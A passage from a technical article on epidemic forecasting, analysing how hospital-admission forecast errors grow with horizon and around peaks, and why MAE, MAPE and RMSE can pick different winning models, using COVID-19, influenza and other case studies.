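| 4 | 5,108 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 2.2 |

For cases, error grows almost linearly, and the week-4 ratio of 3.7 is close to the 4 that a constant growth-rate error would produce. But the derivation concerns log error, so Bosse and colleagues' regressions for scores on logged counts are a fairer test. They give ratios of 1.8, 2.6 and 3.2 for weeks 2, 3 and 4, which is still nearly linear but slower growth.

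The score for deaths only doubles. Random noise in small counts explains this better than independent shocks, which would add less error each week, whereas the actual weekly additions rise slightly, from 3.1 to 3.9. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 53, even a forecaster who knew that mean exactly would expect a WIS of about 4.1, nearly half the actual week-1 score. For 10,163 cases, the same calculation gives 57, or 4% of the week-1 score. If noise is the reason, error should also grow faster where deaths are more numerous. It does in the fitted equations, where the week-4 ratio is 2.0 at 10 deaths a week and 2.6 at 1,000. Noise doesn't explain why the ratio for cases falls from 4.5 at 100 cases a week to 3.4 at 100,000.

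Hospital admissions lag infection by more than positive tests do and by less than deaths do, and there are usually fewer admissions than positive tests but more than deaths. Error in admission forecasts probably also grows at a rate between the other two, but these regressions can't confirm that.

### The same mistake on the way up and on the way down

The absolute error is the percentage error multiplied by observed admissions. As the horizon lengthens, the log error grows, but admissions also change, rising before a peak and falling after it.

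The persistence baseline shows this clearly. Suppose it predicts 1,000 admissions for each of the next four weeks, and admissions then either rise or fall by 30% a week:

| Weeks ahead | Rising: observed | Error | % error | Falling: observed | Error | % error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 300 | 23% | 700 | 300 | 43% |
| 2 | 1,690 | 690 | 41% | 490 | 510 | 104% |
| 3 | 2,197 | 1,197 | 54% | 343 | 657 | 192% |
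| 4 | 2,856 | 1,856 | 65% | 240 | 760 | 316% |

The baseline's growth-rate error is constant in both cases, at 0.26 a week during the rise and 0.36 a week during the fall, so its log error grows exactly fourfold. Its absolute error grows 6.2-fold in the rise and 2.5-fold in the fall, while its percentage error grows 2.8-fold in the rise and 7.4-fold in the fall. After a peak, therefore, growth in the absolute error slows while growth in the percentage error speeds up.

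When a forecast is too high, its percentage error has no upper limit, but its absolute error can't exceed the forecast itself. The baseline's absolute error can therefore approach 1,000 as admissions fall, but not exceed it. When a forecast is too low, its absolute error has no upper limit, but its percentage error can't exceed 100% because admissions forecasts can't be negative.

### Does Omicron fit?

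The persistence baseline's errors in the Omicron wave, from the daily results of Wang and colleagues, look like the falling case:

| | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, daily admissions | 76 | 132 | 182 | 222 |
| Increase on the week before | | 56 | 50 | 40 |
| MAPE | 28% | 53% | 86% | 131% |
| Increase, percentage points | | 25 | 33 | 45 |

A MAPE of 131% is possible only if some of the forecasts were far too high.

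MAE grew 2.9-fold and MAPE 4.7-fold, a smaller gap than in the example of a pure 30% decline, where they grew 2.5-fold and 7.4-fold. A smaller gap is expected because the forecasts were not all made during the decline, and admissions did not rise and fall at the same time in every state. When teams made their forecasts on 3 January 2022, admissions were already declining in eastern states but had yet to peak in California and Texas.

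The match also has a second cause. When the baseline's WIS is split into its penalties, the penalty for predicting too high rises almost in a straight line, from 17 on day 7 to 34, 52 and 68. It should have levelled off if shrinking admissions alone had slowed the growth in MAE. The penalty for predicting too low levelled off instead, at 18, 34, 48 and 56. The most likely reason is that forecasts made during the December climb were too low for the first weeks, but by the fourth week some of their target dates fell at or after the peak, when admissions had stopped rising or were falling back towards their starting level. So the growth in MAE slowed largely because the wave peaked within the forecast window, while the growth in MAPE accelerated because counts were low afterwards.

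In the Delta wave, the baseline's MAPE grew only 1.8-fold, but it included roughly constant noise from the mismatch between raw and smoothed counts, which made up most of the 29% error on day 1. If this noise is independent of the rest of the error, the two combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. Removing 29% in that way leaves about 15%, 27%, 40% and 52% on days 7, 14, 21 and 28, which is close to a straight line with a growth factor of about 3.5. This correction is rough, because the rule is exact for root mean squares and MAPE is an average of absolute values.

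### Why the first week is easier

Many of the people who will enter hospital next week have already caught the virus. Early in the pandemic, patients entered hospital about five days after their first symptoms on average, according to studies that Wang and colleagues cite. The incubation period adds to the delay between infection and admission. If that delay were exactly nine days, every admission in the first nine days of the forecast would come from a past infection, and every later one from an infection that had not happened yet.

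During Omicron, the lag between a surge in cases and a surge in admissions was shorter, about 3.6 days, so past infections determined less of the forecast.

Forecasters can't observe infections directly, but case counts give a partial view of them. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* tested how much case counts help, using forecasts for individual English hospital trusts (the organisations that run public hospitals) from September 2020 to April 2021. Models that used cases generally did better than those using only past admissions. But to forecast further ahead than the delay between a positive test and an admission, such a model also needs a forecast of cases. Perfect case forecasts could improve the admissions forecasts, but the case forecasts available in real time sometimes made the admissions forecasts worse than a simple trend.

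*Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the combined projections for England as a whole that government and university modellers produced between November 2021 and December 2022. The MAE for the first seven days was again generally much lower than for later weeks, except in early January and mid-July 2022, when admissions had just passed a peak. Past infections already implied a decline by then, but the models were still using data that mostly showed a rise.

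### Why turning points are so costly

At a peak the growth rate changes sign, so a forecast that extends the recent trend makes a much larger growth-rate error than the persistence baseline does. If admissions grow by 30% a week to a peak of 1,000 and then fall by 30% a week, the trend forecast misses by 600, 1,200, 1,854 and 2,616 admissions over the next four weeks, while the baseline misses by 300, 510, 657 and 760. Most real peaks are rounder than this, which narrows the gap, but the trend forecast still has the larger error.

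The models behind the English projections all tended to predict too high, most of all around peaks, and too low around troughs, but by less. Manley and colleagues found that the combined projection's MAE was highest around peaks, while its log-scale score was worst around both peaks and troughs. This pattern follows from the growth-rate derivation, because a forecaster can be as wrong about the growth rate at a trough as at a peak, but the same mistake produces a smaller absolute error when there are fewer admissions. The modellers were told to assume that only population immunity would change, so strictly these were projections, not forecasts. However, England had almost no legal restrictions in that period, so policy changes can explain little of the error.

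Other evaluations found similar errors. In a US military forecasting challenge in 2022–23, which covered cases and outpatient visits, *Predicting COVID-19 and Respiratory Illness* found that forecast peaks came later than observed ones, and that the delay was more pronounced four weeks ahead than one. Some of that delay is expected from any model that relies heavily on the latest level. Plotted against the weeks it predicts, a persistence forecast made $h$ weeks ahead is the observed curve shifted $h$ weeks later, so its peak is $h$ weeks late. *Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models* examined eight COVID-19 peaks in US states and found that one hospitalisation model often greatly overestimated the size of the peak, even in releases made around or after it.

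Detecting a peak takes time, even after it has happened. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a reanalysis of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, found that its method could not have identified the three turning points until 5 to 10 days after they occurred. With a delay like that, about a quarter of a four-week forecast period passes before the model starts predicting the change in direction.

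### Can anyone foresee a peak?

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that nobody can calculate the date of a peak with certainty before it arrives. Their case rests on a model of an epidemic under lockdown. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate $q$ per day and leave it at a rate $p$. Infected people transmit the virus at a rate $\beta$, and recover or die at a combined rate $\lambda$. As long as only a small part of the population has been infected, the daily growth rate of active cases eventually settles at

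$$\beta\,\frac{p}{p+q} - \lambda$$

If the growth rate under lockdown is still positive, the lockdown only slows the epidemic, but if it is negative, cases peak and decline. The curve bends downwards at first either way, so forecasters can't tell from the bend which is happening.

In the model fitted to Spain, a small change in one parameter determines whether the epidemic eventually grows or shrinks. With the fitted values $\beta = 0.425$, $\lambda = 0.021$, $q = 0.062$ and $p = 0.007$, the long-run growth rate is 0.022 a day, so the epidemic keeps growing. If $p$ is 0.002 instead, meaning that 0.2% of confined people leave each day rather than 0.7%, the long-run rate is −0.008 and the epidemic eventually shrinks. Two weeks into the lockdown, however, the model gives growth rates of 0.167 and 0.160 a day, a difference that noisy case counts would easily hide. Over the following four weeks,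 active cases would multiply about 11-fold with the fitted $p$ and about 7-fold with the lower one. *What models can and cannot tell us about COVID-19*, an article from the New England Complex Systems Institute, makes the same point about interventions in general, that a very small change in their strength can make the difference between exponential growth and exponential decay.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's active cases up to 29 March 2020. The model fitted the past data well, but the 95% interval for the future ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, and the probability of any peak was 26%. Spain did peak around 18 April. That doesn't count as a failed forecast, because the forecast was based on existing measures continuing, and the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

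When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on simulated data with no errors or gaps, the range of possible futures still widened quickly, and adding more days of data did not always narrow it. This suggests that bad data were not the main problem. The model did better after the peak, but observed cases still departed from its most likely path about two weeks into the forecast.

Chance also limits forecast accuracy. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* showed in theoretical models that an outbreak's final size can remain highly uncertain even when the forecaster knows its parameters perfectly. Chance matters most when few people are infected, because randomness in individual transmissions mostly averages out in a statewide wave.

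There is some evidence that a model can predict a turn from rising to falling admissions, even though these arguments show that the peak can't be dated precisely in advance. On 3 January 2022, the neural network of Wang and colleagues predicted such a turn. It overestimated the height of the peak, but by less than the hub's ensembles did. The network was much more accurate than the other models around the Omicron peak, but less accurate than the four-week ensemble on two forecast dates during the climb and one during the decline. The test was retrospective and covered a single wave. States peaked at different times, so a model could learn from the early ones, which is an advantage that a national model of a first wave, like the one for Spain, does not have.

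### Recursive and direct forecasting

Error can grow partly because of how a model forecasts the later weeks. In recursive forecasting, the modeller trains a model to predict one step ahead, then feeds each prediction back in as if it were an observation, so errors in earlier predictions carry into later ones. If a daily model overestimates each day's growth factor by 1%, its forecast is 7% too high after one week, 15% after two, 23% after three and 32% after four.

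In direct forecasting, the modeller trains a separate model for each horizon. The week 4 model, for example, predicts admissions directly from today's data. It doesn't use the week 3 prediction, so errors in that prediction can't carry over. If growth usually fades within a month, the model can also learn that pattern from past outbreaks. However, this approach requires training more models, and forecasts for neighbouring days may be inconsistent. A third option is to train one model that predicts all the days at once.

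Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, give an idea of how badly recursion can go. They simulated 324 outbreaks, had 14 models forecast the number of patients in hospital (not admissions) 7 and 14 days ahead, and then repeated the test on COVID-19 data from five countries in 2020. One of their models, a vector autoregression, predicts tomorrow's hospital patients, new infections and mobility from recent days, then uses those predictions to predict the day after, and so on. Other models were mechanistic, meaning that they use equations for how people become infected and recover. Here is the MAPE for some of them, after Béchade and colleagues discarded each model's worst 5% of errors:

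| Model | Simulated: 7 days | 14 days | Ratio | Real: 7 days | 14 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average (baseline) | 55% | 100% | 1.8 | 26% | 38% | 1.5 |
| Vector autoregression | 31% | 110% | 3.5 | 22% | 44% | 2.0 |
| ARIMA (autoregressive) | 32% | 135% | 4.2 | 22% | 48% | 2.2 |
| Linear regression on past days | 76% | 545% | 7.2 | 21% | 90% | 4.3 |
| SEIR-Mob (mechanistic) | 21% | 41% | 2.0 | 21% | 44% | 2.1 |
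| SIRH3 (mechanistic) | 24% | 47% | 2.0 | 25% | 53% | 2.1 |

In the simulations, the two mechanistic models' errors roughly doubled in the second week, as expected if the growth-rate error stayed constant. The autoregressive models' errors grew much more. With a constant growth-rate error, a forecast 31% too high after one week would be 72% too high after two ($1.31^2 = 1.72$), but the vector autoregression's error averaged 110%.

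Recursion alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because mechanistic models also step forward one day at a time from their own output. In their equations, however, the number of susceptible people falls, which eventually stops the growth. Most of the difference also disappeared on the real data, where the vector autoregression and ARIMA deteriorated about as much as the mechanistic models, and only the regressions on past days did clearly worse. Béchade and colleagues did not test a direct version of any model, so we can't tell from their results how much switching to one would help.

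The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that avoiding recursion doesn't prevent error growth. By their description, their network never takes its projections as inputs, yet its MAE grew by a larger factor than any hub model's in both waves. They attribute the network's growing uncertainty mainly to error propagation, as the model "increasingly relies on projections rather than direct observations". Given the network's inputs, the likelier cause is that the data available on the forecast date contain less and less information about later weeks, which affects every strategy equally.

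Specialising by horizon reduced error in the Omicron wave. The mixture of 7-, 14- and 28-day networks had a lower MAE on every forecast day than 15 networks that each predicted all 28 days. The reduction totalled 167 admissions per state over the 28 days, or about 6 a day.

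## Why can MAE, MAPE and RMSE pick different winners from the same forecasts?

MAE, MAPE and RMSE always rank models in the same order on a single target, such as one state's admissions in one week. If one model misses by 30 and another by 50, squaring each miss and taking the square root returns 30 and 50, and dividing both by the same observed count doesn't change which is smaller. The rankings can differ only when an evaluator averages over several targets, because RMSE then gives extra weight to large misses and MAPE gives extra weight to misses where admissions were low.

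A column headed "RMSE" in a results table can hide this, because it may be based on single forecasts. For each forecast in their simulated outbreaks, Béchade and colleagues took the square root of the single squared error, called it the RMSE, ranked their models by it and then averaged the ranks. Absolute or percentage errors would have given exactly the same ranks. Yet RMSE and MAPE seem to disagree in their results. At 7 days, the vector autoregression has the best average RMSE rank, at 0.29 on a scale from 0 (always best) to 1 (always worst), compared with 0.34 for a simple exponential curve, but the curve has a much lower MAPE, at 17% against 31%.

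A rank shows that another model was closer, but not by how much, so a model that is often among the closest and sometimes far off does better on average rank than on average error. The vector autoregression fits that description, even though Béchade and colleagues discarded each model's worst 5% of percentage errors. Squaring doesn't contribute to the difference, because they calculate "RMSE" separately for each forecast, and the RMSE of a single forecast is its absolute error. They also describe one ensemble's weights as optimised for RMSE, but the weights minimise the sum of these single-forecast values, which is equivalent to minimising MAE.

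### What one missed admission costs

Suppose a state records 100, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 admissions in four successive weeks, and three models miss by these amounts:

| Observed | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 (50%) | 5 (5%) | 160 (160%) |
| 200 | 50 (25%) | 10 (5%) | 160 (80%) |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) | 160 (16%) |
| 2,000 | 350 (17.5%) | 500 (25%) | 160 (8%) |
| **MAE** | **125** | 179 | 160 |
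| **MAPE** | 24.4% | **13.8%** | 66% |
| **RMSE** | 180 | 269 | **160** |

Model A has the lowest MAE, B the lowest MAPE and C the lowest RMSE. An evaluator who reported only one measure could name any of the three as the best.

MAE gives an error of one admission the same weight in every week, while MAPE divides it by that week's observed count. An error of one admission in the week with 100 therefore adds as much to MAPE as an error of 20 in the week with 2,000. C does so badly on MAPE because an error of 160, which is tolerable at the peak of the wave, is large in the first week, when C forecast 260 admissions and 100 arrived.

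In RMSE, the weight depends on the size of the miss itself. Raising a miss from 5 to 6 adds 11 to the sum of squares, while raising one from 500 to 501 adds 1,001. B's forecasts for the two quiet weeks are excellent, but they barely affect its RMSE. The busiest week dominates, by an amount that depends on the measure:

| Share of the model's total error that comes from the week with 2,000 admissions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
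|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 94% | 86% | 25% |
| Absolute error | 70% | 70% | 25% |
| Percentage error | 18% | 45% | 3% |

A ranking can therefore depend on very few forecasts. If B had missed the busiest week by 300 instead of 500, its RMSE would have fallen from 269 to 180, level with A's, and its MAE from 179 to 129, slightly worse than A's.

*Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025), a study of hand, foot and mouth disease, describes MAE as emphasising typical misses and RMSE as giving more weight to large misses around epidemic peaks. The description of RMSE is right, but MAE reflects typical misses less well when targets differ a lot in size. B's MAE is 179, but two of its four misses are 10 or less, and most of the 179 comes from one week.

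Errors per head of population give another weighting. Wang and colleagues trained their neural network on admission rates instead of counts so that it would learn evenly from states of all sizes. A per-head error corrects for population, as MAPE does, but unlike MAPE it does not correct for the phase of the epidemic. It gives a missed admission in a given state the same weight at the peak as in a lull, whereas MAPE gives it far more weight in the lull. The network was therefore trained with one weighting and judged with three others. This is common and need not be a mistake, but none of the published rankings measures how well the network did at exactly the task it was trained for.

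### RMSE and the spread of the misses

The gap between RMSE and MAE has an exact form. Write $a_i$ for the size of the miss on target $i$. The variance of any set of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. The mean of the squared misses is RMSE squared, and the mean miss is MAE, so

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{Var}(a)$$

For model A, this gives $125^2 + 16{,}875 = 32{,}500$. For model C, whose misses are all the same size, it gives $160^2 + 0 = 25{,}600$. A is closer on average, but its misses vary so much in size that its RMSE is higher. MAE and RMSE rank two models in opposite orders exactly when the model with the smaller average miss has enough extra variance in the size of its misses to outweigh that advantage.

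This is the variance of the absolute errors, so a low value doesn't mean that a model is unbiased. Model C could overshoot by 160 every week, a pure bias that would be easy to correct, and still have the lowest RMSE.

With $N$ targets, RMSE ranges from 1 to $\sqrt{N}$ times MAE. It reaches the upper limit when a model gets every target right except one. For the 51 places that Wang and colleagues scored on each date, that limit is about 7. The actual ratios, averaged over each wave, are between 1.7 and 2.1. Errors drawn from a single bell curve centred on zero would give a ratio of about 1.25, so the actual errors are more unequal, probably because the states differ so much in size.

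In practice, MAE and squared error sometimes rank models differently, though less often than one might expect. Bleichrodt, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*, compared 12 models on weekly mpox cases one to four weeks ahead. They used nine data series: one each for six countries, two for the United States from different sources, and one for the world. They reported mean squared error, which gives the same ranking as a pooled RMSE because taking the square root at the end doesn't change the order.

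In France, where the epidemic had two separate peaks, a standard time-series model called ARIMA had the lowest mean squared error at every horizon. One week ahead, however, a model that builds the epidemic curve out of overlapping smaller waves had a lower MAE, at 80.9 cases, less than 10% below ARIMA's. By the identity, its errors must have varied more in size than ARIMA's, with some worse misses.

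The model with the lowest MAE also differed from the one with the lowest squared error in Germany at three and four weeks and in the United Kingdom at one and two weeks. That makes at least 5 such differences among 36 combinations of series and horizon. Usually the same model was best on both measures, as in the US series from Our World in Data, where one ensemble was best at every horizon.

### MAPE and where the misses fall

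MAPE has a similar relationship with MAE. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, and each percentage error is the product of a miss and one over the observed count. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{MAPE}}{100} = \text{MAE} \times \overline{\left(\frac{1}{y}\right)} + \text{Cov}\!\left(a, \frac{1}{y}\right)$$

where the bar means the average over all targets. In the example, the average of $1/y$ is 0.004125. Model C's misses don't vary with the count, so the covariance is zero and its MAPE is $160 \times 0.004125$, or 66%. If B's misses had been equally unrelated to the count, its MAPE would have been 74%. It is 13.8% because B's large misses all fall in weeks with many admissions.

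If two models have the same MAE, the one with the lower RMSE has errors more even in size, and the one with the lower MAPE has its larger errors where admissions were higher. These properties tend to conflict, because moving error from quiet weeks into busy ones lowers MAPE but often makes the errors more unequal, which raises RMSE. When models are close on MAE, RMSE and MAPE may therefore well rank them in opposite orders.

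If one model is closer than another on every target, it wins on all three measures. The measures can therefore rank two models differently only if each was closer on at least one target. If every target has the same observed count, MAPE is MAE divided by a constant, so the two measures rank models the same way.

Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) unintentionally give an example of this last case in an older influenza evaluation, *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*. They used six versions of one simulation model to forecast the height of the peak repeatedly during the 2013–14 season. They concluded that different error measures lead to different rankings, but for one US region their MAE and MAPE values rank all six versions identically. Dividing MAE by MAPE gives about 1,025 for every version, to within rounding, as one would expect if every forecast was for the same peak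 of about 1,025 weekly cases. In that situation, the two measures must give the same ranking.

RMSE reversed the MAE ranking of versions 3 and 6. Version 3 had a slightly lower MAE than version 6 (3,263 against 3,311) but a higher RMSE (5,147 against 4,949). Version 4 had the lowest error on all three measures.

Tabataba and colleagues proposed settling such conflicts with a consensus ranking, which averages a model's ranks over several error measures. In the example of models A, B and C, it would put A first, with one first place and two seconds. But the result depends on which measures the evaluator includes, and some of them may repeat each other. In the influenza comparison, MAE and MAPE produced the same ranking, which unintentionally gave absolute error double weight. A consensus rank also doesn't show why the measures disagree, which is often the most useful thing to know. Knowing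 that B is excellent in quiet weeks and poor at the peak helps a hospital planner more than knowing that its average rank is 2.3.

### Error as a share of total admissions

One way to avoid MAPE's sensitivity to small counts is to add up all the misses first and then divide by total admissions. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) calls this the weighted mean absolute percentage error (WMAPE) and describes it as more robust than MAPE when some observations are at or near zero. It is a percentage, but it ranks models exactly as MAE does:

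$$\text{WMAPE} = \frac{\sum |y_i - \hat y_i|}{\sum y_i} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\bar y}$$

The average count $\bar y$ is the same for every model, so dividing MAE by it can't change the order. In the example, total admissions are 3,300, and WMAPE is 15.2% for A, 19.4% for C and 21.7% for B. A report that gives both MAE and WMAPE for the same forecasts therefore compares the models in only one way, even though one measure is absolute and the other relative.

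The equivalence holds only if every model is scored on the same targets. Suppose B's team had not submitted a forecast for the busiest week. Its MAE over the remaining three weeks would be 72, below A's 125 over all four. Its WMAPE would be 16.5%, worse than A's 15.2%, because leaving out the busiest week also removes most of the admissions from the denominator. Neither comparison is fair, because B would have skipped the hardest week.

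The order of averaging also affects WMAPE. Suppose the two smaller counts in the example came from a small state and the two larger ones from a large state. If an evaluator calculates WMAPE for each state and then averages the two, the results are 14.2% for B, 23.3% for A and 58.7% for C. This is the same ranking as under MAPE, because both states now count equally whatever their size. A reader who sees "WMAPE" in a study of many places needs to know whether the researchers pooled the places or averaged over them.

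The measures can also disagree when one of them excludes some of the forecasts. *Assessing the performance of time series prediction models for hemorrhagic fever* compares four models across Chinese cities and leaves months with no reported cases out of MAPE. It treats RMSE as a primary measure and MAPE as a secondary one, which is reasonable for counts that low. But if MAE still includes the months with zero cases, a model that predicts 30 cases in one of them has a larger MAE and an unchanged MAPE. MAPE would then omit false alarms in months with no cases, even though percentage measures are usually most sensitive to false alarms in quiet periods.

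### Reversals in the Delta and Omicron waves

The comparison by Wang and colleagues contains both kinds of reversal. These are their errors averaged over all 28 forecast days, with MAE and RMSE in daily admissions per state:

| Wave | Model | MAE | MAPE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Neural network | 44.1 | 31.1% | 88.2 |
| Delta | Four-week ensemble | 50.1 | 34.2% | 106.0 |
| Delta | Persistence baseline | 57.2 | 41.9% | 118.9 |
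| Delta | Trained ensemble | 72.5 | 43.1% | 151.6 |
| Omicron | Neural network | 65.7 | 26.7% | 111.7 |
| Omicron | Four-week ensemble | 108.1 | 41.3% | 193.4 |
| Omicron | Persistence baseline | 132.3 | 61.0% | 227.0 |
| Omicron | Trained ensemble | 133.3 | 47.4% | 243.0 |

The neural network ranks first and the four-week ensemble second on all three measures in both the Delta and Omicron waves. In Delta, the rest of the ranking is also the same on every measure. In Omicron, the persistence baseline beats the trained ensemble for third place on MAE and RMSE but clearly loses to it on MAPE.

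This disagreement matters because a useful model should beat the baseline, which assumes that nothing will change. The trained ensemble's MAE was no better than the baseline's, but its MAPE was more than a fifth lower.

The MAEs are nearly equal, so by the covariance formula, the gap in MAPE must come from where and when the misses occurred. The trained ensemble's larger misses were in places and weeks with more admissions. Wang and colleagues' maps for one forecast date, 3 January 2022, are consistent with this: both hub ensembles tended to predict too high in more populous states. Overshooting in California by several hundred admissions a day adds a lot to MAE and RMSE but much less to MAPE. The baseline's percentage errors, by contrast, grew very large late in the wave.

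The margins differ greatly. The baseline leads on MAE by 1.1 admissions, less than 1%, and the average covers only ten forecast dates. If the baseline's average error on one of those dates had been 11 admissions higher, the order would have reversed. The baseline leads on RMSE by 16 admissions, or 7%. The trained ensemble leads on MAPE by 13.6 percentage points and is ahead on all 28 days. These margins are best read as a tie on MAE, a modest advantage for the baseline on RMSE and a substantial one for the trained ensemble on MAPE.

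Looking at individual days shows how the order changes with the horizon. The trained ensemble starts ahead on every measure. It loses its lead on RMSE at day 11 and its lead on MAE at day 14, so for three days in between, MAE and RMSE disagree about the same pair of models:

| Day | MAE, baseline | MAE, trained ensemble | RMSE, baseline | RMSE, trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101.5 | **97.5** | 174.0 | **172.0** |
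| 11 | 109.9 | **106.7** | **188.0** | 188.7 |
| 12 | 116.8 | **114.2** | **200.1** | 203.7 |
| 13 | 123.4 | **121.9** | **212.0** | 217.0 |
| 14 | **131.6** | 135.6 | **225.8** | 239.5 |

On day 12, the trained ensemble's RMSE is 1.78 times its MAE and the baseline's is 1.71 times, so the ensemble's errors were slightly more unequal. The models' scores are also close, with RMSEs only 0.7 admissions apart on day 11. Wang and colleagues averaged the RMSEs of the separate forecast dates. A pooled RMSE, which gives more weight to the worst dates, could easily reverse the day 11 ranking. These three days show how the metrics can disagree, but they are poor evidence that either model was better.

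In the Delta wave, the rankings of the neural network and the four-week ensemble differ more persistently. On day 28, the network has the lower MAE (86.4 against 89.3) and RMSE (170 against 183), while the ensemble has the lower MAPE (53.6% against 54.1%). Half a percentage point on one day would mean little by itself, but the ensemble has the lower MAPE on 13 of the last 14 days, while the network has the lower RMSE on all 28 days.

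The fourth week as a whole is close to a controlled experiment, because the two models have the same MAE to one decimal place:

| Delta, average of days 22 to 28 | MAE | MAPE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.6 | 51.0% | 154.8 |
| Four-week ensemble | 78.6 | 48.2% | 164.3 |

The two models have the same MAE, so they differ only in how their errors are distributed. The network's errors were more even in size, which lowers its RMSE. The ensemble's larger errors occurred more often where admissions were high, which lowers its MAPE. A planner who most wants to avoid a very large error in any one place would prefer the network, while one who wants small percentage errors in small and large states alike would prefer the ensemble, though neither advantage is large.

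The network loses its lead on MAPE on day 15, when its forecasts switch to a different set of trained networks. Its MAPE jumps from 27.3% to 34.7%, just above the ensemble's 34.6%. Its MAE jumps too, but its lead on MAE was larger, so it stays ahead for another week. The wave averages support Wang and colleagues' claim that their model consistently outperformed the others on every measure in both waves, but in the Delta wave its lead on MAPE comes almost entirely from the first two weeks.

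### How often does the winner change?

In other recent studies, the best model clearly changes with the error measure. In *Multisource Early Warning Framework Integrating Regional Pathogen Surveillance and Baidu Index Data*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built ten models to predict reported respiratory infections in Beijing one week ahead. The model that combined past cases, laboratory results from other regions and internet searches had the lowest RMSE, at 16,658 cases. This was 73.5% lower than the RMSE of a model using only past cases and the season. But a simpler model using past cases and search data had the lowest symmetric MAPE, a variant that divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the observed count. Liu and colleagues interpret this as better relative performance in quiet periods.

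Liu and colleagues made RMSE their main measure because they wanted to predict the number of cases, and by that standard the combined model is the right choice. It missed by 10,303 cases on average, and by the identity above, the standard deviation of the size of its misses was about 13,100 cases. A few busy weeks must therefore have contributed much of the squared error. The test period was only about 30 weeks long, so the ranking by RMSE may depend on fewer than ten of them. Liu and colleagues also recalculated the errors separately for the busiest quarter of weeks and for the rest. When the measures disagree, this is better than choosing one overall average because it directly tests whether each model's advantage comes from busy or quiet weeks.

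*Predicting the frequency of positive laboratory submissions*, a study of a pig virus in Ontario, compared four time-series models. An exponential smoothing model with no trend or seasonal term had the lowest RMSE (4.6) and MAE (3.8) but the highest MAPE (41.7%). Its forecasts hardly followed the rises and falls in the data. It resembles model C in the example. A nearly flat forecast through the middle of the data never misses by very much, so its RMSE is low, but when counts are low it overshoots by a large proportion, which raises its MAPE. Such a forecast would be of little use to someone who wanted warning of a change.

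Elsewhere the winner is the same on every measure, and only the lower places change. *Epidemiological Characteristics and Incidence Trends of Hemorrhagic Fever With Renal Syndrome* compares four models of a rodent-borne disease in the Chinese province of Shandong, tested on the 12 months of 2024:

| Model | MAE | MAPE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters | 6.4 | 34.6% | 7.6 |
| SARIMA | 9.2 | 46.7% | 11.1 |
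| Prophet | 9.5 | 68.1% | 11.3 |
| XGBoost | 11.0 | 55.7% | 16.9 |

Holt-Winters, a smoothing method with trend and seasonal terms, has the lowest error on all three measures. Prophet is the worst of the four models on MAPE, which contradicts the accompanying text's claim that error rises progressively from SARIMA to Prophet to XGBoost. By the identity, XGBoost's errors have a standard deviation of about 13 cases, compared with about 6 for Prophet. Prophet probably does worse on MAPE because it missed by similar amounts all year, including in months with few cases, while XGBoost made a few large errors in busy months.

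A much larger comparison suggests the same. In *EpiCastBench*, Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 40 epidemic datasets covering eight diseases. TimesFM and Chronos-2, two models pretrained on large collections of time series, had the lowest typical errors on all four measures used, which included MAE, RMSE and symmetric MAPE. Lower in the rankings, the positions of two neural networks, N-BEATS and N-HiTS, depended on both the measure and the horizon.

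Panja and colleagues also tested whether the differences in average rank were larger than expected by chance. The two leading models were clearly ahead of most others but did not differ significantly from each other, although TimesFM ranked first at long horizons and Chronos-2 at shorter ones. Few of the smaller comparisons include such a test. Without it, reversals that reflect a real difference between models, such as the 28-day lead on MAPE in Omicron, are hard to distinguish from those that might have disappeared with another forecast date.

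## Which number should a forecaster report under each measure?

A forecaster can change a model's ranking by reporting a different summary of the same predictive distribution as the point forecast. The mean minimises expected squared error, the median minimises expected absolute error, and a number below the median minimises expected absolute percentage error. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that comparing point forecasts means little unless the forecasters knew beforehand which measure would be used to score them or which summary to report.

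### Three best answers from one distribution

The best number to report under absolute error is the median. Raising a forecast by one admission reduces the error by one if the outcome turns out higher than the forecast, and increases it by one if the outcome turns out lower. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it. With squared error, the change also depends on the size of the miss, so the best number to report is the mean, where the expected misses above and below are equal.

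With percentage error, each gain or loss of one admission counts as $1/y$, where $y$ is the outcome, so low outcomes count for more. If the predictive distribution has density $f(y)$, the best report is the median of a new distribution whose density is proportional to

$$\frac{f(y)}{y}$$

Gneiting calls this the (−1)-median. It is never above the ordinary median, and *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes that it is sometimes much lower.

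The textbook chapter *Error measures* illustrates this with a six-sided die. Forecasting the mean roll, 3.5, gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while forecasting 2 gives 52%. The lower number does better because the reweighting gives the six outcomes weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to 2.45, and the running total passes half of that at 2. The die's distribution is symmetric, so MAPE favours a low report even when the outcomes are not skewed.

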